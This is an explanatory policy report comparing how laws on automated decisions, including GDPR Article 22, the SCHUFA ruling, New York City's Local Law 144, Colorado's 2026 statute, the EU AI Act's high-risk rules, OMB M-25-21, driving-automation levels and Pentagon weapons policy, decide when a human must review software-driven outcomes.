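Suppose the nursing facility asks for another week for the woman and her plan refuses. An auditor could request these records, in this order:

1. the software's prediction, with the date it was made;
2. any reassessment of the woman after that date;
3. the reviewer's screen, the documents the reviewer opened and the time of the decision;
4. every other denial by the same reviewer that day, with timestamps;
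5. the reviewer's approval rate for similar requests, and any targets or bonuses.

The first three concern her case, and the other two concern the reviewer's working conditions. A denial that mentions a therapist's note from day 12 and explains why she can manage at home is good evidence of a real review, even if the reviewer agreed with the software. If the stated reason would fit any patient and the reviewer issued 40 denials in the same minute, the reviewer probably signed the denial without reviewing her case.

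Federal law requires human review in the man's case only on appeal, so an audit has to start with the appeal. If he did not appeal, the auditor can still check whether the plan applied its own coverage terms correctly.

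## Rules that apply only to solely automated decisions

The rules that protect the woman in the pneumonia case require a professional to review a refusal, however much of the work software did. Data protection and hiring laws often depend instead on how much of the decision the software made. Such laws do not apply if a person took a large enough part, so an organisation can leave their scope by adding a person.

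In a hypothetical case, an employer receives 500 applications for one job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter opens the top 20 and chooses whom to interview. The other 480 applicants receive rejections, although nobody has read their applications.

Baum and Laux point out that whether a person is a gate or a switch depends on how one defines the process. The recruiter is a gate for interviews, because nobody gets one until the recruiter acts. The 480 rejections happen by default, so for them the recruiter is a switch, who could at most scroll down and pick someone out. A person clearly took part in the hiring, but it is much harder to argue that a person took part in rejecting applicant number 300.

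### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". This includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their performance at work. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

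*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, explains that the EU's highest court treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. That helps the 480, who may not know that software rejected them.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

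An employer would probably rely on the contract exception. European data protection regulators accept in their joint guidelines that a business with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. An employer with 500 applications has a weaker claim, since a recruiter could read them all in about a week. The regulators also warn organisations against inventing human involvement to escape Article 22. For the involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

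### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the data behind the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline, kept the details as a trade secret, and maintained that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse and sued after it declined to act. The administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on December 7, 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*.

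The arrangement seemed to fall between two organisations. SCHUFA's calculation was automatic, but SCHUFA lent no money. The lender decided on the loan, but could say that an employee had made the decision. The Court's reasoning had four steps:

1. "Decision" is a broad term, and it can include the result of calculating a person's ability to pay.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and producing it was profiling.
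3. Lenders relied on the score so heavily that it significantly affected the applicant.
4. If the score were only a preparatory step, applicants would lose their protection. SCHUFA would hold the information about how it worked but would owe no duty under Article 22, while the lender would owe the duty but lack the information.

For the third step, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of a poor score as leading "in almost all cases" to a refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

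A company that scores people can therefore no longer avoid the article merely because another company's employee signs the final letter. A recruitment platform whose scores lead employers to reject candidates almost automatically may itself be making decisions about them. By the same reasoning, the length-of-stay prediction in the pneumonia case could be a decision if the plan almost always ended coverage on the predicted date, though the GDPR does not govern an American patient's plan.

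Some lenders' decisions may still fall outside the rule, because the Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the rule to apply. A lender that refuses 95 of every 100 people with a poor score resembles the lender in the case, but one that refuses 60 may not. Even a 95% refusal rate does not prove reliance, because a careful employee who read every file might refuse the same people. An applicant who wants to show reliance needs figures that only the lender has.

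The ruling also concerned a score that one company passed to another. The same reasoning seems to apply to an employer that ranks applicants with its own software, but the Court did not have to decide that. The exceptions also still apply. Michalsons, a law firm, reports that the case went back to Wiesbaden for a decision on whether German law validly authorises such scoring.

### The British test and the European proposal

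The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

The wording is an improvement on "solely" because, under the statute's text, a signature that adds nothing doesn't count as human involvement. But the act gives people less protection than EU law does when a decision counts as solely automated. An employer in the EU needs one of the three exceptions before it lets software reject the 480 applicants, while one in Britain needs an exception only if it uses sensitive data. The British employer has to tell applicants about the decision and let them challenge it, so a person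 reads an application only if the applicant asks.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own amendment to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The amendment would list the circumstances that permit solely automated decisions and clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. This clarification would weaken the best argument against the employer with 500 applications, which is that a recruiter had time to read them. The amendment would keep the word "solely" and the right to human intervention. The existing article applies unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt the proposal, so an analyst should check its progress.

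### New York City's three-part test

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and the employer has given candidates certain notices.

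"Substantially assist" might cover almost any ranking that a recruiter looks at, but DCWP's rules limit it to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including human judgment. An employer that gives the ranking 30 per cent of the weight, experience 35 per cent and a work sample 35 per cent falls outside all three, though the ranking could still determine who gets the job. In its comment on the draft rules, *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research institute Data & Society objected that the definition was narrower than the City Council had intended.

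*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how employers used this discretion. In it, 155 student investigators acting as job seekers checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found bias audits from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent).

The findings do not show that 95 per cent of the employers broke the law. Some may have used no such tool or sent their notices by email. Others may have used one and decided that the law did not cover it, or completed an audit and withheld it. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, which the paper calls "null compliance". Two employers could use the same model, and a candidate could have the protection of an audit at only one of them, depending on how each employer describes its internal process.

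The published audits may not be typical. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, a conventional threshold in American discrimination law. If software advances 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.8. The audit law sets no minimum ratio, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a reason to decide that its tool is out of scope, since publishing the figure could invite a discrimination claim.

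DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Because these figures count problems, they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies failed to comply. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent never reached DCWP. This was a serious weakness because enforcement depended on complaints.

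DCWP accepted most of the recommendations and has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert, describes a larger budget, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Better enforcement should find defective audits among employers that admit the law applies to them. To find violations among the rest, inspectors have to learn how recruiters use the rankings. DLA Piper reports that DCWP has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

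Even full compliance with Local Law 144 would not require a person to review the 480 applications. DLA Piper says candidates have a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process, but *Null Compliance* explains that the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability. Local Law 144 is a disclosure law triggered by automation, and a candidate who dislikes the tool may have no option except to apply elsewhere.

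### California and Colorado

The privacy regulations that California adopted in 2025 cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces a person when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement, and involvement counts only if it meets the test of knowledge, analysis and authority. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the privacy agency deleted that language before adopting the rules. As a result, the rules don't cover many tools that merely advise a recruiter.

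Businesses that already use covered technology for hiring have until January 1, 2027, to comply. They must tell applicants about it beforehand and explain its role on request. They must normally also let people either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But when hiring, an employer can refuse opt-outs if it uses the software only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and if the software works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. The 480 may therefore be covered by the regulations and still have no way to reach a human reviewer.

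California's civil rights regulations apply more widely. They cover systems that make or facilitate employment decisions, so involving a recruiter does not exempt the employer. They apply discrimination law to the result and require employers to keep records, but do not require anyone to review an application. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes compliance as becoming more complex for employers in the state.

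Colorado has moved furthest from rules limited to solely automated decisions. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act, which regulated "high-risk" systems, with a narrower statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. The law applies only to decisions made from that date, so no applicant can use it yet in December 2026.

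The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, and the definition explicitly lists ranking and scoring. A recruiter's involvement does not affect whether the law applies. After an adverse outcome, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can then ask for meaningful human review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to the software's output.

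The duty to provide that review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute also exempts software that summarises or organises information for a human reader without scoring or recommending anyone. An employer could therefore replace the ranking with a one-line summary of each application. Leaving an applicant's best qualification out of the summary might have the same effect as a low score.

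Most of the act does not apply to FDA-regulated devices, or to hospitals and health plans covered by federal health privacy law, except when those hospitals and plans make employment decisions. A Colorado hospital that uses software to screen nursing applicants may have to offer a rejected applicant a human review, but the act does not give that right to a patient whose treatment the hospital's software influenced.

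### Which rules reach the 480

The table applies each trigger to the original example and to a variant in which the recruiter, with the ranking on screen, spends ten seconds on each of the 500 applications, or about 83 minutes in total.

| Rule | Trigger phrase | The 480 unopened applications | If the recruiter glances at all 500 | What a covered applicant gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Probably covered | Covered if the glance is a formality | Protection from the decision unless an exception applies; usually human intervention on request |
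| UK act of 2025 | "no meaningful human involvement" | Covered | Probably covered, but open to dispute | Information, a chance to respond, and human intervention on request |
| California privacy rules, from 2027 | "substantially replace" human decision-making | Probably covered | Covered if the recruiter fails the three-part test | Notice and an explanation; opt-out or appeal unless the hiring exception applies |
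| New York City, Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" | Covered if the ranking alone decides who is read | Covered if the ranking outweighs every other factor or overrules the recruiter | A published bias audit and a notice |
| Colorado, from 2027 | "materially influence" | Covered | Covered if the ranking affected the outcome | An explanation, and human review if commercially reasonable |

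All five rules probably apply to the 480 applicants, because the ranking was the only reason that nobody read their applications. The employer's best reply is that the recruiter saw the whole list and chose to stop at 20. But the recruiter knew nothing about applicant 300 except the rank, so choosing where to stop was not the same as considering the people below that point.

The variant is a harder case. Ten seconds is too short to weigh an application against the ranking, so the employer should fail the European, British and Californian tests. But an applicant or regulator would need the recruiter's timing logs to prove it, while the employer can truthfully say that a person looked at every application. Colorado's trigger avoids this argument because it depends on whether the ranking affected the outcome, though that may also be difficult to prove. The EU AI Act draws a different kind of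 boundary and would cover such recruitment software because of its purpose.

### Whether sole automation is a sensible trigger

The main argument for these triggers is the staff time that human review would take. At five minutes each, the 480 applications would take a recruiter 40 hours. NYU Langone, a hospital system, reported in the comment docket for DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that it had 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one financial year. Five minutes on each would take about 30,700 hours, a year's work for some 15 people. NYU Langone's complaint was about the law's notice period of ten business days, which it said would prolong staff shortages, but its figures show why large employers don't want to read every application.

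A regulator that can examine only a few employers could also reasonably start where no person checked the decisions. Broader rules may put employers off useful tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some in New York had avoided AI hiring tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. Avoiding these tools does not necessarily help applicants. Another commenter in the docket argued that recruiters without software typically scan a CV for ten seconds, decide by instinct and record no reason. The commenter offered no data, but Local Law 144 does not require employers to audit their human recruiters for bias.

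However, the trigger makes a nominal reviewer the easiest way to comply. In the variant, 83 minutes of a recruiter's time might remove the employer's duties to 480 people, who would gain almost nothing from such a brief review. The trigger also rests on the assumption that a decision is safer once a person takes part, which the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt. "Sole basis" clauses in insurance law have the same weakness. The employer also decides, at least at first, whether the recruiter did enough, using records that the applicant never sees. The New York study suggests that outsiders can learn little under such a system.

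Cost is a strong argument against a duty to read every application, but a much weaker one against a duty to tell people that software ranked them or to keep a record of which files a recruiter opened. Colorado partly separates these duties. It requires notice no matter how large a part the recruiter played, but requires human review, the expensive step, only on request and where commercially reasonable.

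That limit could still defeat the purpose, because if all 480 rejected applicants asked for review, the employer could argue that a week of a recruiter's time was too much for one vacancy. The attorney general must adopt rules on the review right by January 1, 2027, and has sole authority to enforce it. Employers normally get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature funded 0.4 of a full-time post for the work.

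## Rules that apply only to listed or classified systems

Under the hiring rules, much depends on how far the recruiter took part. That matters much less under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, whose human oversight duties apply to systems classed as "high-risk" because of their purpose or the product they belong to. Software that ranks job applicants is on the act's list, so an employer can't escape the duties by having a recruiter glance at all 500 applications. The duties don't apply to software outside the high-risk class, even if nobody checks its decisions.

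### Two routes into the high-risk class

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for comment in May, describe two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first is through Annex III, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. The second applies to an AI system that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, if the law on that product requires an outside body to assess it. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, including the law on medical devices.

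A system's class usually depends on the purpose its maker (the "provider" in the act) gives it. According to the European Commission, a disclaimer does not keep a system out of the high-risk class if the maker's examples or marketing promote a high-risk use. A general-purpose chatbot also counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out the listed uses. An employer that turned a low-risk chatbot into a tool for screening applicants could take on the maker's duties.

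The hospital's two programs in the pneumonia case would be classified through the product route. European device rules generally put software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in a class that needs outside assessment, so the sepsis alert would be high-risk. The antibiotic program probably would be too, even if it gave the doctor a list of drugs and the guideline behind them. The United States does not treat that version of the program as a device because the doctor can check its basis, but in Europe the doctor's ability to check does not change the class.

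Lawmakers have since made the product route less demanding. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the act, shows a new provision that lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law gives equivalent protection. The provision covers Article 14, which requires makers to design for human oversight, but not Article 26, which requires the hospital to put competent people in charge of that oversight. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify the products and duties concerned.

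LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports a December 2025 proposal for a larger change, which would move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where cars and aircraft are listed. Only a few of the act's provisions apply directly to Section B products, and the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. The European Commission gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component, because a fault could steer a car into a collision. Lane assistance can therefore be high-risk without the act's oversight duties applying to it. If lawmakers adopted the proposal, the sepsis alert would keep its high-risk label, but any oversight duty would have to come from device law.

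### What the oversight duties require

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises Articles 14 and 26. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to trained and competent staff with enough authority.

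Neither article requires a person to examine each decision. An employer could comply by appointing a capable overseer who checks a sample of the rankings and can suspend the software, even if no one read most of the 480 rejected applications. The act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

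Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, points out that a regulator can easily see whether an organisation assigned and trained an overseer, but not so easily whether the overseer can still catch errors. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament ruptures from MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

### How a maker can leave the list

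Article 6(3) lets the maker of a system on the Annex III list treat it as not high-risk if it does only one of the following:

- **A narrow procedural task**, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- **An improvement to finished human work**, such as clarifying the wording of a decision without changing its substance.
- **A check for unusual patterns in past decisions**, as long as it does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
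- **A preparatory task**, such as finding the legal provisions that a case handler will need.

These exceptions don't apply to systems that profile people, as the GDPR defines profiling, so they don't cover most software that ranks job applicants. The maker assesses its own system, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reverse the assessment and fine a maker that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

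Bauer reads the draft guidelines to mean that a person's presence does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot overturn the output. The European Commission goes further, saying that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list and that a maker cannot reclassify a system simply by requiring a person to take part. In one example, recruiters may review and override a ranking of candidates, but the system is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the software's own task is narrow or preparatory.

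The draft also deals with makers who divide a system into harmless-looking parts. If several modules together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system, even if each module alone would qualify for an exception. The same applies to AI agents that work through linked steps.

The draft is weakest on summaries. The Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on health benefits, reasoning that the handler must review the relevant information in the reports. But, as with Colorado's exemption for summaries, information left out of a summary can affect the decision. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to exempt software, so the act does not ensure that the handler opens the reports.

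### Whether a health insurer's decision is on the list

Annex III mentions health coverage in two places. Point 5(c) lists software for "risk assessment and pricing" in life and health insurance, which covers decisions about whether to insure someone, on what terms and at what premium. Point 5(a) lists software used by or on behalf of public authorities to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits, including health care, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

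The Commission considers that a private insurer's decision on a claim fits neither entry. Its draft excludes claims management from point 5(c) because the software checks whether a claim is valid under the policy or calculates what to pay. The Commission accepts that the result may affect how much use the customer gets from the insurance, but distinguishes claims management from assessing risk.

A patient could challenge that reading. The same draft defines risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide, among other things, whether to "deliver" insurance services. A program that denies coverage for a nursing facility because it predicts a quick recovery is evaluating the patient as well as the policy. The draft also gives no example of prior authorization. Still, the insurer has the better argument for now, because the claims example addresses the point directly. The guidelines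 are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

A public insurer faces a much wider rule. Point 5(a) covers software that grants or refuses benefits, whereas most American review laws exclude approvals. The European Commission gives the example of software that decides which applications for health care need closer examination. This software is high-risk even though a case handler makes the referral.

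The pneumonia case shows how uneven the result would be if the same five outputs came from a hospital and insurers in the EU.

| Output | Probable class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | High-risk | Medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Antibiotic recommendation | High-risk | Medical device, whether it names one drug or several |
| Nursing facility approved, public insurer | High-risk | Grants a public health benefit |
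| Nursing facility approved, private insurer | Not high-risk | Claims management |
| Coverage ends on the predicted day, public insurer | High-risk | Reduces or ends a public health benefit |
| Coverage ends on the predicted day, private insurer | Not high-risk | Claims management |
| Hospital's payment reduced | Not high-risk | Concerns a claim from a company, not from a person |

The draft places software that estimates healing time to manage hospital beds outside the entry on emergency care. This is reasonable because a wrong estimate mostly inconveniences the ward. The software would be high-risk if a public insurer used its estimates to stop paying for a patient's care, but probably not if a private insurer did. The private insurer's patient might still have rights under Article 22 of the GDPR if no person took a real part in the decision.

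### When the European duties start

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The act originally set their start dates as August 2, 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices and vehicles. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them, partly because the technical standards that makers need were late. The new dates, which Cobalt also lists, are December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

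Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore buy ranking software in November 2027 and use it for years without having to meet the oversight duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. To determine whether the duties apply, an auditor needs to know a system's purpose and the date it went on sale, and needs a record of its design changes.

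The classification guidelines could also change before they are formally adopted. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gave July 23, 2026 as the closing date for comments. Anyone who relies on the claims management example should check whether it is still in the adopted text.

### High-impact AI in American federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) drew a similar boundary for the federal government's own software in April 2025. Its memorandum M-25-21 applies special safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor these systems, assess their impact, train staff, and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give affected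 people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply.

The memorandum also lists uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including allocating care in public insurance. That category appears to include the WISeR pilot in traditional Medicare. The memorandum probably does not cover a Medicare Advantage insurer that runs its own software, because it governs what agencies do, not what they require of the industries they regulate.

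A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so having a clinician sign a WISeR refusal does not automatically take the software out of scope. But an agency could argue that its clinicians rely on the medical record and use the software only to sort requests, in which case the output might not be a principal basis for any decision. FDA's independent review criterion also depends on how much people will rely on the software, and in both cases an organisation with an interest in the answer judges this first.

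An agency's chief AI officer can also waive one or more of the safeguards for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The second ground is broad enough to worry about, but the agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary, which at least shows outsiders where to look. An agency doesn't need a waiver if it decides that a presumed high-impact system is not high-impact, so auditors should ask for those decisions too.

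M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum after about a year. OMB could replace M-25-21 just as quickly, so the auditor should confirm which memorandum applied on the date of the decision.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Carmakers and regulators classify driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within its approved area or conditions.

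The legal boundary usually falls between Levels 2 and 3. In California, a company needs a permit to test a car at Level 3 or above on public roads, and separate permits to test one without a driver or to offer it to the public. Level 2 systems need none of these. Tesla classifies Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driving software it sells to customers, as Level 2, so owners can use it on city streets without the company holding a testing permit. A company testing a Level 4 car on the same streets needs a permit even with a trained safety driver at the wheel.

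Crash reporting rules also differ, though less. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, requires companies to report serious crashes in which either kind of system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Since June 2025, its order has no longer required companies to report a Level 2 crash that leads only to a towed car. For automated driving systems, companies must report those crashes and even minor ones above a threshold of property damage. NHTSA therefore has a fuller record of crashes involving automated cars than of those involving the far more numerous Level 2 cars, which makes it hard to compare their safety.

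Level 2 status has not fully protected manufacturers. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver had been using Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. California's motor vehicle department found in December 2025 that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" had misled buyers. It dropped a threatened suspension in February 2026 after Tesla changed its marketing.

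Lawmakers are shifting responsibility for driverless cars to companies. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to ticket. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially.

### Weapons that select targets and software that suggests them

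The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 divides weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. The directive requires that the design of both types let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

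That phrase does not require a person to approve each strike. As an extra safeguard, senior officials review autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Some systems are exempt, including certain defences against missile attacks that come too fast for a person to respond to each missile. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

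Software can find, track and prioritise potential targets without making a weapon autonomous, as long as the operator still selects which ones to engage. If an officer has ten seconds to accept each suggestion, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, even though the software has done most of the selecting. An insurance doctor who signs a recommended denial is in a similar position.

Software that recommends targets but is not part of a weapon may fall outside the directive, which governs weapon systems. For example, an intelligence program might suggest a building to strike, an officer might approve it, and a pilot might drop an ordinary guided bomb. The law of armed conflict and military targeting rules would still apply to the strike, but the directive's senior review would not cover the program that suggested the building. The EU AI Act would not cover European forces' use of such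 a program either, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The Pentagon can revise the directive without Congress. Anyone who cites it should check the date of the current version and any separate policy on AI for targeting.

### How far the comparison with health care goes

In all of these fields, the organisation that builds or uses the software is often the first to classify it, and giving a person a role can qualify it for a category with lighter rules. A carmaker keeps its system at Level 2 by requiring the driver to supervise it, and a weapon stays semi-autonomous because an operator selects the target. Decision support software can stay outside device regulation because a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations. In practice, these people may do little more than accept what the software proposes.

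The categories have quite different legal effects, however. Level 2 status keeps the driver responsible for the whole journey, but NHTSA can still investigate the software and seek a recall, and it receives reports of serious crashes. When FDA's criteria exclude a program from the device definition, FDA loses the equivalent powers and mandatory reports. The doctor remains responsible for the patient's care, but no regulator can readily see whether the same program is failing other doctors.

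Drivers also have advantages over an insurer's reviewer. They can see the road for themselves, and they have strong reasons to pay attention because a mistake may injure them. A reviewer may see only the file that the software assembled, and may never learn that a refusal was wrong. Drivers who supervise automated systems still become inattentive, which is a reason to expect even less from a reviewer with 72 seconds per case.

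## Drafting a requirement that follows the decision

The man in the pneumonia case can lose his nursing facility coverage on day 14 without a clinician seeing his file and without anyone breaking a rule. The gaps come from particular words, such as "device", "insurer", "denial" and "solely". Someone drafting a better rule has to replace them, and most replacements require somebody to spend time or money.

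### The product or its effect

A rule can apply to a kind of product, as FDA's device rules do, or to an effect on a person, such as losing coverage. A product rule lets one regulator test a program once for everyone who buys it, and makers know before launch whether they must comply. But the maker can describe the product's purpose with the rule in mind. A general-purpose chatbot also has no fixed purpose to describe.

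An effect rule protects both patients equally, whatever their plans call the software. It is harder to apply because almost every program in a hospital affects someone. A drafter can make it easier to apply by listing the effects, such as refusing, reducing or ending care, instead of using a word like "significant". Some effects also happen too quickly for prior review. A sepsis alert should reach the nurse without waiting for approval, so a rule for alerts has to rely on checks afterwards.

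Using the word "AI" to define what a requirement covers also causes problems. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report chapter by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, compares state laws on automated prior authorization. The laws in Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska cover only AI, while those in California, Illinois and Texas also cover rules-based algorithms, which follow fixed if-then instructions. Some interviewees feared that inconsistent definitions would lead to overregulation of basic tools. Advocates for patients and providers wanted a broad definition, and one of them had found a coding error in a state's algorithm that led to denials of care for large numbers of people. That example favours the advocates, since a mistake harms a patient just as much when a simple program makes it. A rule about effects can avoid the dispute by not mentioning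 AI.

The two approaches can work together, with the product as the unit for testing software and the decision as the unit for human review.

### Every case, denials only or a sample

Suppose a plan makes 100,000 decisions a year, refuses 10 per cent of requests, and needs ten minutes of a reviewer's time per file.

| Who gets a review | Files | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | About 16,700 |
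| People whose request the plan refuses | 10,000 | About 1,700 |
| A random 5 per cent | 5,000 | About 830 |

Reviewing every decision would occupy about eight people full-time, mostly to confirm approvals that patients are happy with. Reviewing only denials takes a tenth of the staff time and has a professional check the decisions where a mistake is most likely to deprive someone of care, but it misses wrong approvals.

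Reviewing a sample of decisions is the cheapest option, but it does nothing for a patient whose file the plan doesn't draw. It is useful for measuring the error rate. If 500 randomly sampled decisions contain no error, the true error rate is below 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the rate were 0.6 per cent, the chance of drawing 500 correct decisions in a row would be 0.994 to the power of 500, or about 5 per cent. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by its size gives approximately the same upper limit. Even a 0.6 per cent error rate across 100,000 decisions could affect 600 people.

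The result also depends on how the plan draws the sample and who checks it. Of 500 decisions drawn from the whole year, only about 50 would be denials. If the checkers find no errors in those 50, that shows only that fewer than about 6 per cent of denials are wrong, so a plan should sample denials separately. If the checkers miss four errors in ten, the 0.6 per cent limit for all decisions rises to 1 per cent.

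Having professionals review every denial and a 5 per cent sample of all decisions would take about 2,500 hours, or 15 per cent of the time for full review. For coverage decisions this looks like the best trade-off, provided that people other than the original reviewers check the sample.

### Who owes the duty

The organisation that issues a decision can require someone to review the file, so the duty to review should fall on the payer for coverage decisions and on the provider for treatment decisions. The vendor, which may also control the logs, should measure the program's failure rate.

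If the law binds only the vendor, nobody near the patient has to review the case. If it binds only the payer, the payer may owe the regulator records that the vendor won't hand over. If the vendor, payer and provider all have the same duty, each may assume that another has done the work. The law can avoid these problems by requiring the payer or provider to review the case and the vendor to supply test results, known limitations and logs. Mello and colleagues recommend that providers demand the vendor's performance data and limitations when they adopt a tool. A large hospital can negotiate for this information, but a small one may need a statute to get it. Vendors will presumably pass on the cost of providing it.

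### Proof and exemptions

A review requirement is almost unenforceable without records. The records an auditor needs are easy to collect if the software logs them automatically. But the same logs let a manager monitor staff minute by minute and press reviewers to shorten their review times. A drafter can require plans to keep the logs for auditors and prohibit plans from using them to set speed targets.

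Records also help only if someone knows to ask for them. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI. People interviewed by MACPAC said that states, too, might not notice a Medicaid plan's automation unless it visibly changed the plan's figures.

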